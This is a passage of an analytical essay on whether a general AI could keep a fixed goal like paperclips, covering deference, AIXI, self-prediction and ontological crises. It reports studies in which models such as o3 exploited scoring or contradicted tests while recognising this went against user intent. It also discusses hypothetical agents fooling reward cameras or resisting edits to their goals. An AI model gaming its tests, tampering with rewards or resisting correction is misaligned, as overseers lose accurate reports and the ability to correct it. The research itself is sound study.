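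### Whether a goal is a conclusion

Loosemore's list of ways a machine can go wrong is good, but every item concerns what the machine believes. The nanny should worry that its conclusion "The drips will raise dopamine more than anything else would" is false. But it didn't infer the instruction "Choose the plan that raises dopamine most" from anything, so finding a flaw in its reasoning gives it no reason to drop that instruction.

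Suppose the programmers meant the nanny to promote happiness in the ordinary sense, but wrote instructions that make it maximize dopamine. Suppose also that it expects the drips to score 100 for dopamine if they work and nothing if they fail, and a programme of picnics to score a reliable 10. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that it has made a mistake and the drips will fail, their expected score is 70, so it chooses the drips. If it thinks the chance of failure is 95%, their expected score is only 5, so it organises picnics. A machine that knows it is fallible may therefore be much more cautious than the one in the story. But the programmers' protest that they never meant dopamine doesn't change either score, even if the nanny believes it completely.

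A commenter below Loosemore's longer version made the same point with labels. Suppose the programmers write code that maximizes a quantity called B001 when they really want B002, and the machine is clever enough to realise this. The commenter asked why it would switch to B002. Loosemore answered that this just repeated the standard story, and that his paper had already shown that story to be incoherent. Another commenter accused him of using "benevolence" to mean both whatever the code counts as benevolent and real kindness. The nanny is right to think the drips benevolent in the first sense, but nothing in the story suggests that it believes they are kind.

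The argument about the machine's early development has the same weakness. A machine that ignored evidence about steel would build bridges that fell down, and it would never become very capable. But a machine that uses all the evidence, including evidence about what its programmers want, can learn as well as any other. It might also behave perfectly early in its development, because the programmers could still switch it off.

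A well-known 2013 reply to an earlier version of Loosemore's argument compares the machine to a genie that understands its owner's wish better than the owner does, but acts on the wish as it was written into the genie. The reply adds that programmers have to write the goal while the machine is still simple. By the time it is clever enough to understand what they meant, it already chooses by what they wrote, and its understanding comes too late to help them write the first version.

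The designers could try adding an instruction such as "when you are clever enough to know what we meant, do that instead". This helps only if they can build a machine that acts on the instruction as they intend. If they can, the machine will correct their mistake, but only because they gave it a reason to.

*Superintelligence 12*, a guide to a chapter of a book by Bostrom, gives the same answer about an AI that people have asked to make them smile: the AI knows what they meant, but doing what they meant is not its goal.

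### Misunderstanding, indifference and deference

Suppose the owner of a café tells a robot to get rid of the queue. If the robot thinks "queue" means the rope barrier by the till, and carries it out to the street, it has misunderstood her. A second robot knows that she wants faster service, but its programmers gave it the goal of having nobody standing in line, so it locks the door. It understands what she meant but is indifferent to it. A third robot, which deferred to her, would choose its actions by what she meant. It would help behind the counter, and ask her when it wasn't sure.

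Designers can also fail when they try to make the robot defer to its owner. If its goal is to get her to say yes as often as possible, it may learn to ask when she is too busy to listen.

Loosemore and Pinker have a good argument against the robot with the rope barrier, since a machine that misread people so badly would not take over the world. Their argument doesn't apply to the robot that locks the door. Loosemore predicts that the nanny will repair itself, but only a machine that already defers to its makers would count their disappointment as a reason to change the plan. He believes that sensible engineers would build machines like this. Perhaps they would, but a machine indifferent to its makers' disappointment would still be possible.

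Loosemore and Yudkowsky disagree about how to make an AI defer to its programmers. Yudkowsky thought it an extremely good idea for an AI to check its code against the programmers' wishes. But he warned that an AI whose goal was to maximize their satisfaction with the code might best achieve it by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why an AI that has to check before acting would rewire anybody's brain without checking first.

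They have different machines in mind. A machine forbidden to do anything without permission could not go ahead with the rewiring on its own, while one built to produce as much satisfaction as possible would have reason to. Loosemore is right that designers could choose the permission rule, but they would still have to make it cover every way of obtaining permission, including the robot's trick of asking at a busy moment. They could not rely on the machine's intelligence to supply the rule.

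Today's language models may make deference easier to build, since they can often say what people meant by an instruction. *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* distinguishes an AI that merely understands human values from one that can be relied on to tell us how good any outcome would be. An AI that merely understands them might lie or stay silent. If its answers were reliable, designers could in principle make them the goal of another machine. Even if the café owner's second robot could describe very well what she wants, somebody would still have to make a robot act on that description.

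### Models that exploit their tests

Experiments on trained AI systems can test part of this argument. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the measure of success without doing the task it was meant to capture. Early examples looked like misunderstanding. One program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant it to be played.

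Language models know far more about what people want. METR, which tests AI models independently of the companies that make them, gave several models programming and AI research tasks and scored the results automatically. It had first tried the tasks on people and AI agents to make sure the instructions were clear. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models from more than one company sometimes exploited flaws in the scoring instead of solving the problem. Most of the examples come from o3, an OpenAI model.

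On one large set of tasks, METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs. It was more than 43 times as common on another set, where o3 could see exactly how the scoring worked, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually reward hacked in every run. METR then asked o3 ten times whether one of its reward-hacking plans adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, though, o3 reliably answered that it had done what the user wanted.

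METR also varied the instructions for one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the problem in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. When the instructions described the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to exploit the scoring in 14 of the 20 runs. METR admits that this scenario was rather contrived and that o3 might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

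People who did the same tasks earned more for better scores. METR knows of only one case of a person cheating this way, though people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

### Results from 2026

This behaviour persists in newer models. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) asked seven AI agents to make predictions from tables of data. Each task contained a shortcut that raised the score on a public test but was useless on a hidden one. Two of the three tasks also contained a real pattern that an agent could use to make fair predictions. The third had no such pattern, so the honest result was that nothing could be predicted.

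The AI judges in this study classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often did little work, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Adding a rule against such shortcuts lowered the average by only 6.2 percentage points. In six of the seven agents, at least 88% of the runs that both judges classified as cheating contained signs that the agent had recognised the shortcut. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned whether its method was valid in about a third of its cheating runs but submitted the result anyway.

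In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) built the conflict into the instructions. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with a specification and five tests. One test contradicted the specification, so no honest solution could pass all five. The agents were told to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that a task would be accepted when all the tests passed. Seven models made 120 attempts each, under varying pressure and sometimes with a warning that a person would review the changes.

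| Model | Attempts with cheating, out of 120 | Cheating attempts in which the model clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |

Of the 467 attempts with cheating, 454 included reasoning that identified the conflict between the test and the specification, so failure to notice the conflict explains very few of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had also rejected the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave it earlier.

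Ozer and Nti then added a short instruction telling the agents that the specification took priority, that they should leave the contradictory test failing, and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. In 280 further attempts, none of the seven models cheated, whereas general warnings against cheating had achieved little in the other studies. Perhaps the new instruction worked because it told the models exactly what to do about the conflict and let them finish the task honestly. The result also means that some of the earlier cheating was a way of resolving contradictory orders rather than indifference to what the user wanted.

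How often models cheat depends heavily on the model and the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that cheating rates ranged from zero for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games and found that a model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) looked at five sets of tasks and found that cheating generally rose from one model release to the next, up to the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. We might expect it to fall if greater intelligence led machines to correct the gap between their instructions and their makers' intentions. The figures depend on how many chances to cheat each task offered, so they don't measure a fixed trait of the models. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding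 Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, found that training models to reason by rewarding them for success made them substantially more likely to exploit their instructions. That kind of training improves a model's skill, but it also reinforces whatever earns the reward.

### What a model's "no" is evidence of

o3 represented the user's goal when it answered that its plan went against the user's intention, but it chose the plan by some other criterion. This is a small, real example of a combination that Loosemore and Pinker found hard to believe. It also doesn't fit Loosemore's diagnosis, because language models are closer to his swarm than to his logical AI. They are neural networks with billions of small elements, few of which stand for anything definite.

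This example is limited because METR questioned o3 after it had made the plan, and a system may be able to judge a plan correctly without having used that judgement when making it. Ozer and Nti's evidence is better on this point because the conflict appeared in the models' reasoning while they were still working, although two of the models provided only summaries of their reasoning.

These results also do not show that any model has a high score as its final goal. METR notes that o3 received no reward for its scores on these tests, and suspects that it learned to exploit scoring during training and carried the habit over. A habit can produce the same behaviour as a goal in familiar situations without guiding the system's plans in new ones. A machine whose only goal was a high score would have exploited METR's tasks whenever it expected to gain by it, but in more than 99% of its runs on the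 larger set, o3 did not exploit the scoring.

Even the attempts in which no model cheated are hard to interpret. When the seven models obeyed Ozer and Nti's added instruction, they may have been deferring to what the user wanted. But the instruction also said that an honest report would be acceptable, so a model whose only goal was to have its work accepted could have behaved the same way.

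## AIXI, a general agent defined with one fixed reward

Some defenders of the paperclip maximizer answer the charge of contradiction with an exact mathematical definition of the kind of agent that critics call impossible. Their example is AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI can learn to do well in an enormous range of situations, and everything it does serves the single aim of collecting as much reward as possible. But critics have a good reply, because nobody could build AIXI and it cannot represent itself.

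### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI takes turns with its surroundings, which Hutter calls the environment. AIXI takes an action, and the environment sends back a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers every one that a computer program could simulate, from a game of noughts and crosses to a planet full of people.

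Before AIXI has seen anything, it gives more weight to simpler environments. The complexity of an environment, *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it, and the environment's starting weight is 2^(−*K*), so each extra bit halves the weight. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates this preference with a typical intelligence-test question, which asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next number is 58. AIXI would still consider the formula possible, but would give it less weight than the rule "add 2" because the formula takes longer to write down.

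Each new percept changes the weights. If the percept had a probability of 0.9 under one environment and 0.1 under another, the ratio of the first environment's weight to the second's is multiplied by nine.

Papers usually print AIXI's rule as one long line of alternating sums and maxima. It is easier to read in two parts:

*Q*(*h*, *a*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ Σₑ *ν*ᵢ(*e* | *h*, *a*) × [*r* + *V*(*h*′)]

*V*(*h*) = maxₐ *Q*(*h*, *a*)

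Here *h* is the history of everything that has happened so far, *a* is an action AIXI could take next, *e* is a percept that might follow, and *r* is the reward in that percept. The term *ν*ᵢ(*e* | *h*, *a*) is the probability of that percept if AIXI is in environment number *i*, and *w*ᵢ is that environment's current weight. The two Σ signs sum over all environments and all percepts. The longer history *h*′ is *h* followed by *a* and *e*, and *V*(*h*′) is the most reward AIXI can expect from then on. *V* is zero at the end of AIXI's lifetime. *Q* is therefore the expected total reward for an action, and AIXI takes the action with the highest *Q*. Some versions count later rewards less than earlier ones.

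AIXI follows the same rule whatever the rewards are for. If a factory owner sends it one unit of reward for each paperclip, it has a reason to make paperclips, and if the owner rewards it for winning at chess, it has a reason to play chess.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, explain in what sense AIXI is the best possible agent. No other agent gets a higher average reward over all environments, weighted by simplicity, though another agent may do better in a particular one. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which this happens. Someone lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table and asks about each in turn, "Yes or no?" The player keeps a note only by saying "yes". By round thirteen any sensible player is saying "yes" every time, but the questioner shoots anyone who says "yes" in that round. A player too dim to have noticed the pattern might say "no" and live, but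 would do worse than the sensible player in most other environments.

### A score for intelligence

Legg and Hutter define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula turns this into a number:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *R*(*π*, *μ*)

In this formula, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's score, *π* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and *μ* is an environment. *R*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The sum includes every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1.

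Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that got the full reward in the third environment and nothing in the others would score 0.125. An agent that got half the reward in every environment would score about 0.44. For the same reason, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, has a very low score. Legg and Hutter show that a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have brought reward would score higher. AIXI has the highest possible score.

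This formula gives an agent no credit for asking whether its reward is worth having. Legg and Hutter treat understanding, consciousness and creativity the same way, counting them only as far as they affect performance. If reflecting on its goals helped an agent earn more reward in some environment, its score would already include that benefit. For instance, an examiner could reward good essays on ethics, and AIXI would learn to write them. But if reflection led the agent to stop caring about reward, its score would fall.

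A critic can fairly object that this measures instrumental intelligence, and Müller and Cannon never denied that instrumental intelligence is compatible with any goal. The formula can't show that they are wrong to require more of a general mind. It does show how much a mind can do without meeting that further requirement, since the environments in the sum include every task that a program could set and grade.

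The score Υ also gives defenders of the paperclip maximizer less support than they might hope. Legg and Hutter say that their agent's goal is fixed in a narrow sense and flexible in a broad one. A dog always wants treats, but its owner can use treats to get it to sit, fetch or roll over. Similarly, AIXI always seeks reward, but its behavior depends on what earns reward. A machine whose only final goal was paperclips would ignore a reward for winning at chess unless the reward helped it get more paperclips. It could therefore score badly on Υ even if it were able to win.

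Some people also object to the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to define intelligence by good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. The objection is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rank real machines, but it matters less for the charge of inconsistency, because an agent with different weights would still consider every environment and have only one goal.

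### An operator who may want quiet

AIXI represents the goals other agents might have inside its hypotheses about the environment, not in a separate list. Suppose AIXI runs a paperclip factory and receives one unit of reward for each clip. It can run the machines at night, when electricity is plentiful, or by day. It isn't sure what the factory's operator wants. An operator who wants clips will let the machines run at night, but one who wants quiet will shut them off as soon as the noise starts.

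| | Operator wants clips | Operator wants quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Night run | 100 clips | 0 clips |
| Day run | 60 clips | 60 clips |

If AIXI assigns a probability of 0.7 to the operator wanting clips, it expects 0.7 × 100 = 70 clips from the night run and 60 from the day run, so it runs the machines at night. If the probability is 0.5, it expects only 50 clips from the night run, so it waits until morning.

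It might move from one belief to the other after a single observation. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.7 that the operator wants clips, and then the operator shuts the office window when the machines start up for a short test. Suppose also that an operator who wants quiet would do this with probability 0.7, and one who wants clips with probability 0.3. The weights are now 0.3 × 0.7 for quiet and 0.7 × 0.3 for clips, which are equal, so the probability that the operator wants clips has fallen to 0.5.

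AIXI would even sacrifice clips to learn more. If it could ask the operator and get an honest answer, it would choose the night run in one case and the day run in the other. At a probability of 0.5, this gives an expected 80 clips, so it would give up as many as 20 for the answer. Genewein and colleagues point out that nobody has to add curiosity to AIXI, because it explores whenever exploring looks likely to bring more reward later.

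In this example, AIXI represents the goal of having quiet, predicts what someone with that goal would do, and changes its plans accordingly, while its own goal stays the same. The operator's wishes affect the formula's weights *w* and predictions *ν*, which AIXI uses to calculate its expected reward. If the operator were a philosopher with a proof that paperclips are worthless, AIXI could learn to predict every line of the proof. If the philosopher then took control of the rewards and rewarded AIXI for planting forests, it would plant them, but only to get the reward.

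The same method works with many agents. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) treat a game and its other players as one "subjective environment" from a single player's point of view. If the game and the other players' strategies are computable, one program can simulate them all, and the player doesn't have to distinguish opponents from the rest of the world. AIXI has a world model by definition, whereas Richens and colleagues had to recover one from an agent's choices.

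### From an impossible agent to possible ones

AIXI itself can't exist, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. Finding the shortest program for something requires knowing which of the shorter candidates ever finish running, and there is no general way to find that out. Programs can approximate AIXI better with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues say brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to make steady gains.

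That alone doesn't make the definition inconsistent. But the critics are talking about a machine that takes over the world, and such a machine would have to be a physical object with limited time and memory.

Armstrong tries to get from AIXI to a machine that could exist. He starts from the fact that someone could pair any measurable goal with a reward signal, so for each such goal there is an ideal agent that pursues it better than anything else could. He then imagines asking this agent, which has impossible resources, to design an AI that could exist in our universe and would achieve the same goal. If the agent succeeds, its design describes a physically possible machine, even though the agent itself is impossible.

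Armstrong then lists what someone who denies this must believe about the forbidden goal. They must hold that no efficient algorithm with that goal could exist in the real world. A being with unlimited intelligence and time would fail to design one, and so would a human society that was desperate to succeed and had a million years, even if a powerful and truthful being had promised to destroy everyone unless they produced the design. They must also hold that no training or evolutionary process could produce such an agent, and that even a rich and highly motivated society couldn't achieve the goal by its own efforts. Armstrong finds all of these claims extraordinarily strong, and thinks the last goes against everything we know about human nature.

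The list is effective, but the thought experiment assumes part of what it is meant to show. Armstrong's argument begins with "if the super-agent can succeed". If no efficient machine could hold the paperclip goal, as the critics believe, the ideal designer would fail too. Armstrong acknowledges that most items on his list follow from the first and only illustrate how strong that first claim is. The ideal designer might also find that the machine that would make the most paperclips is one that wants something else, like the machines that changed their goals to win other agents' trust. A society that made paperclips to avoid destruction would be pursuing them as a means of staying alive. It could still pass Armstrong's test for having a goal, which is whether an agent reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, without caring about paperclips for their own sake.

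A simpler argument doesn't require an ideal designer. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (Marks, 2024) quotes a version that Yudkowsky wrote in 2013. Yudkowsky describes a machine with two parts. The first part makes factual predictions of how many paperclips there would be if the machine took a given action. The second part compares the predictions and sends the action with the highest number to the motors. If the first part predicts 40, 900 and 12 paperclips for three actions, the machine takes the second action.

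All the general intelligence is in the first part. It has to understand steel, merchants and armies well enough to make predictions about them, and anyone who accepts that a machine could take over the world already accepts that it could make such predictions. The second part needs no more intelligence than a set of kitchen scales. A critic who thinks the whole machine is impossible must explain why connecting the second part to the first would damage the predictions, or why nobody could connect them.

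But some of the actions would change the machine itself, for instance by rewriting its program. The first part would then have to predict what the rewritten machine would do. The argument therefore works for a physical machine only if the first part can make predictions about the machine it belongs to, which AIXI can't do.

### Reward instead of paperclips

AIXI maximizes the reward it receives, not the number of paperclips. Suppose a camera over a tray counts the clips and sends AIXI one unit of reward for each. AIXI would have reason to fill the tray, but it would have even more reason to hold a photograph of a million clips in front of the camera if it learned that the camera would count them.

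Legg and Hutter discuss this weakness, saying that their framework would become meaningless if the agent had complete control over its rewards, because a perfect agent would always give itself the maximum. They compare this to a person taking drugs, and suggest that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that rewarded the agent according to the state of the world.

Another solution is to replace the reward *r* in the formula with the number of paperclips in the world that each hypothesis simulates, whatever the camera recorded. The photograph would then be useless, because the hypothesis that best explained what AIXI saw would contain a photograph and no extra clips. But somebody would have to specify what counts as a paperclip in every possible program, including programs that describe the world only as atoms or fields. The specification might also fail if the machine's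 concept of a paperclip changed.

An AIXI that tricks the camera is very general and has one fixed goal, so it is a counterexample to the claim that a general mind must have broad interests. But it isn't a paperclip maximizer, so a critic could accept that an ideal agent might maximize a number forever and still doubt that a general mind could stay fixed on something in the outside world.

### A player outside the game

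Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without believing that the game is simulating them. Similarly, AIXI considers only computable environments, and because AIXI itself is not computable, none of those environments can contain it. Researchers call an agent "embedded" if it is part of the world it acts on, as every real machine is.

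This matters for the inconsistency charge, which is about a mind that can think about itself and about the goals it could have had. Although AIXI can represent an operator who wants quiet, it can't represent itself as an agent that wants reward and might have wanted something else.

Suppose a technician offers to edit AIXI's program so that it will want quiet. A maximizer that understood its own place in the world would see that the edit threatened its goal and refuse. AIXI can only represent the edit as interference with its controls. It might resist because losing them would reduce its reward, but it wouldn't understand that its goal was about to change. AIXI keeps its goal because, in the formula for *V*, the same maximizer of the same reward makes every future choice, not because it has compared its goal with others and decided to keep it.

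A critic can therefore say that AIXI falls under the first branch of the charge, because it doesn't represent everything that a general mind should. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) argues that a system needs a model of its world "with itself in it" to act intelligently. It cites the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who thought that advanced problem solving required a system to represent its own goals and resources as well as the situation around it. By this standard, AIXI lacks something that intelligence requires, even though it has the highest possible score on Υ.

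That standard may be too strict for an ideal agent that nothing can damage or edit, but it seems right for a machine that has to hide its plans, protect its hardware and improve its own software. So a defender who wants to use AIXI needs a version that can represent itself.

### Agents that predict themselves

The most direct repair is to have the agent treat its own actions as part of what it predicts. Ordinary AIXI predicts percepts and takes its actions as given. Wyeth and Hutter studied a version called joint AIXI, which looks for programs that would produce the whole sequence of actions and percepts together. They proved that its predictions can fail even in a very simple environment, where each percept copies the action before it. If an adversary picks the actions deviously enough, joint AIXI never learns to predict the copies reliably. A standard adjustment that makes the probabilities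 add up to one fixes this for environments without randomness. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself.

A deeper difficulty is that an agent able to predict a whole class of worlds usually has to be more powerful than anything in those worlds, so it can't be in them itself. Self-prediction can also lead to paradox. For example, if a machine computes whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then outputs whichever is less likely, any definite answer it computes will be wrong.

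Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, avoid this by using a reflective oracle. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary source of answers that a program can consult. A program can query a reflective oracle about whether some program, possibly itself, will output 1 with probability greater than *p*. The oracle must return yes if the true probability is higher than *p* and no if it is lower. If the probability is exactly *p*, the answer may be random.

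Letting the oracle answer at random removes the paradox. When the contrary machine queries whether its own chance of outputting 1 is greater than one half, the oracle returns yes or no with equal probability. The machine does the opposite, so it outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the case where the oracle may answer at random.

Leike and colleagues used such an oracle to construct a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses of agents who are unsure which strategies in the class the others are using. Each agent can therefore treat the others as possible opponents, which ordinary AIXI can't do with another AIXI. No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but there is one whose answers get closer and closer to those of one such oracle, though nobody can tell how close they are at any given moment. Nine years later, Wyeth and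 colleagues corrected and extended these results, and built an agent with consistent beliefs about its own strategy.

With the oracle, a predictor can also learn the copying pattern that joint AIXI failed to learn. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) considers sequences in which every second digit repeats the one before it, while the remaining digits may follow no computable rule. An ideal predictor with access to a reflective oracle still learns the repetition. The proof compares it with a rival that has the repetition built in and uses the predictor's own forecasts for the other digits. The oracle makes this rival one of the predictor's hypotheses, so the rival can't outperform the predictor for long.

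*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest in making the agent part of its world. Its agents consider whole universes that include both the agent and its surroundings, and they predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Genewein and colleagues credit this work with addressing both AIXI's inability to see itself in the world and its inability to consider other agents like itself.

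An agent's choices can change when it represents itself as part of the world. Suppose two copies of the same agent must each decide, without communicating, whether to share a delivery of steel or grab it. If both share, each makes 3 paperclips, and if both grab, each makes 1. If only one grabs, it makes 5 and the other makes none. An agent that treats its own choice as separate from the world will grab, because grabbing makes it more paperclips whatever the other copy does. But if the agent sees itself as part of the world, it can reason that its copy will probably make the same choice. It then shares, because each copy makes 3 paperclips if both share and only 1 if both grab.

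Meulemans and colleagues show that this expectation follows from the preference for simple hypotheses. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents, so the agent initially considers it more likely. Many decision theorists would still say that the agent should grab, since sharing doesn't cause the other copy to share. But both kinds of agent want as much reward as possible. As with the operator, a new belief changes the action but not the goal, and this time the belief is about the agent itself.

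These agents are better evidence against the charge than AIXI because they can represent themselves, so an inability to do so can't explain why they keep their goal. But it is easier to predict what such an agent will do than to work out what it would want after an edit, and the theory is less help with the second question. Wyeth and Hutter admire the version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle, but they point out that it still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat a chance to improve itself.

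## A maximizer whose concept of a paperclip changes

An agent like AIXI that counted paperclips instead of reward would need a definition of a paperclip in its own concepts, but a flexible mind replaces its concepts as it learns. Suppose a maximizer at first models the world as solid objects on a table, and its utility function adds one for every object of the type "paperclip". Later it learns physics and models the same table as fields and particles. The new model makes better predictions but contains no objects, so the utility function has nothing to count.

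An agent's ontology is its account of what kinds of things exist. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent as facing an ontological crisis when a new ontology leaves its goal undefined. The paper's example is a machine that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The machine defines temperature by the movement of atoms, and then adopts a quantum model that may not include atoms.

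Critics can also use these crises to argue that the maximizer is inconsistent. *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) argues that a machine could take over the world only by doing pioneering science, which would put it through one crisis after another. Humans, it argues, survive such crises because our goals are loose. Someone making coffee in the morning has slightly different priorities when walking across campus that evening, and so responds differently to the new picture of the world. The essay infers that any mind capable of science must be open to drifting values, so a maximizer rigid enough to stay with paperclips would never learn enough to be dangerous. But this follows only if every mind must get through a crisis the way humans do, a condition the essay itself states as an "if".

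### From four squares to five

De Blanc looked for a more systematic solution. In his setting, the agent has an old model of the world and a new one, each with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state. Both models use the same actions and observations, but the utility function *U* is defined only on the states of the old model.

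He connects the models with a map *φ* (the Greek letter phi), which gives the probability *φ*(*o* | *s*) that a new state *s* corresponds to an old state *o*. The value of a new state is the average value of the old states it corresponds to:

*U*′(*s*) = Σₒ *φ*(*o* | *s*) × *U*(*o*)

To find *φ*, he also builds a second map, from old states to new ones, and requires that the maps let each model approximate the other's predictions. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates that result back, it should get nearly what the new model predicts. The same should hold in the other direction, and for observations. De Blanc measures each error with a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and has a computer search for the two maps with the smallest total error.

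De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can step left or right, but sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the map that the computer found. The last column applies the same map to a goal de Blanc did not consider, standing on the third of the four squares.

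| New square | Matching old square | Value if the goal was old square 4 | Value if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over exactly. But an agent that wanted old square 3 now treats the middle of the corridor as half a success, although its old goal included no half successes.

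A maximizer's behavior can change when objects in its new model only partly match those in its old one. Suppose the old model contained only straight wires and paperclips, and the new one also contains half-bent wires, which the map between the models assigns equally to straight wires and paperclips. A half-bent wire is now worth half a paperclip. If the machine can half-bend three wires in the time it takes to make one paperclip, it gets the value of 1.5 paperclips instead of 1 by half-bending wires, so it stops making paperclips.

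De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. The search also got stuck at several different answers, and he reports the best from ten runs. A deeper problem is that somebody has to decide how to measure the errors and how much each kind should count. A different measure could favour a different map, and the agent's goal doesn't specify which measure to use.

Even the easy case depends on an assumption about what the agent wanted. In a corridor of four squares, "the right-hand end" and "three steps from the left-hand end" are the same place. In a corridor of five, an agent that had wanted to be three steps from the left-hand end should stop one square short of the right-hand end. De Blanc mentions this answer but considers it slightly less plausible. The old utility function only gave square 4 a value of 1, which fits both descriptions.

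### Taylor's oblique minds

De Blanc assumes that the agent's values stay fixed while its beliefs improve, and then need translating to fit the new beliefs. Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, doubts that minds divide so neatly into values and beliefs. She mainly argues against Yudkowsky's strong version of orthogonality, which differs from the version Miller and colleagues attacked with their bargaining cases. Yudkowsky's version holds that building an intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder than working out how to achieve that goal. Taylor takes this to imply that the program for such an agent is about as long as a program for the intelligence and a description of the goal combined.

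She also rejects the opposite view, which she calls diagonality, that all final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. In her view goals are oblique, meaning that they tend to change as a mind gets smarter, but minds that start differently need not end up with the same goals.

One of Taylor's arguments is based on ontological crises. Smarter agents adopt more realistic ontologies, and the easiest goals to state are those that fit the ontology an agent already has. The concept of a paperclip fits the ontology of a mind about as intelligent as a human. A far more intelligent mind would have to use what Taylor calls "warps" to force the concept into an ontology where it no longer fits. She finds de Blanc's solution to ontological crises unsatisfying, but says a satisfactory one would change her mind about this argument.

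Taylor also argues that an agent's choices don't show where its beliefs stop and its values start. Suppose one machine thinks it is equally likely to be in world A or world B, and values a paperclip the same in both. A second machine thinks A is twice as likely as B, but values a paperclip in A only half as much. For the first machine, the prospect of a clip is worth 1/2 × 1 in either world. For the second, it is worth 2/3 × 1/2 in A and 1/3 × 1 in B, which are also equal. The two machines will therefore always make the same choices. Nobody expects an agent's beliefs to stay fixed as its intelligence grows, so Taylor thinks we shouldn't expect its values to either.

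Taylor rightly considers this one of her weaker arguments. It shows what an observer can't infer from behaviour, but a machine may still have separate parts inside. Yudkowsky's two-part design, in which one part predicts paperclips and the other compares the predictions, has exactly the division that Taylor doubts. She answers that simple designs of this kind tend to break down when given enough computing power. A vast search for good predictors can turn up a process with aims of its own, which then takes over the rest. This is a serious risk for anyone building the two-part machine, but it doesn't show that no version would work.

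Taylor's most interesting evidence comes from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It works like a betting market among a growing number of programs. Some statements are undecidable, meaning that they can be neither proved nor refuted from the axioms, and the method could give such a statement any of a wide range of probabilities. These probabilities resemble values in that the axioms don't determine them, but they also resemble beliefs, because they shift as the method makes them fit its other probabilities. Taylor expects a machine's view of what counts as a paperclip to behave similarly. No fact settles whether a half-bent wire is a paperclip, but the machine might keep changing its answer as it thought more.

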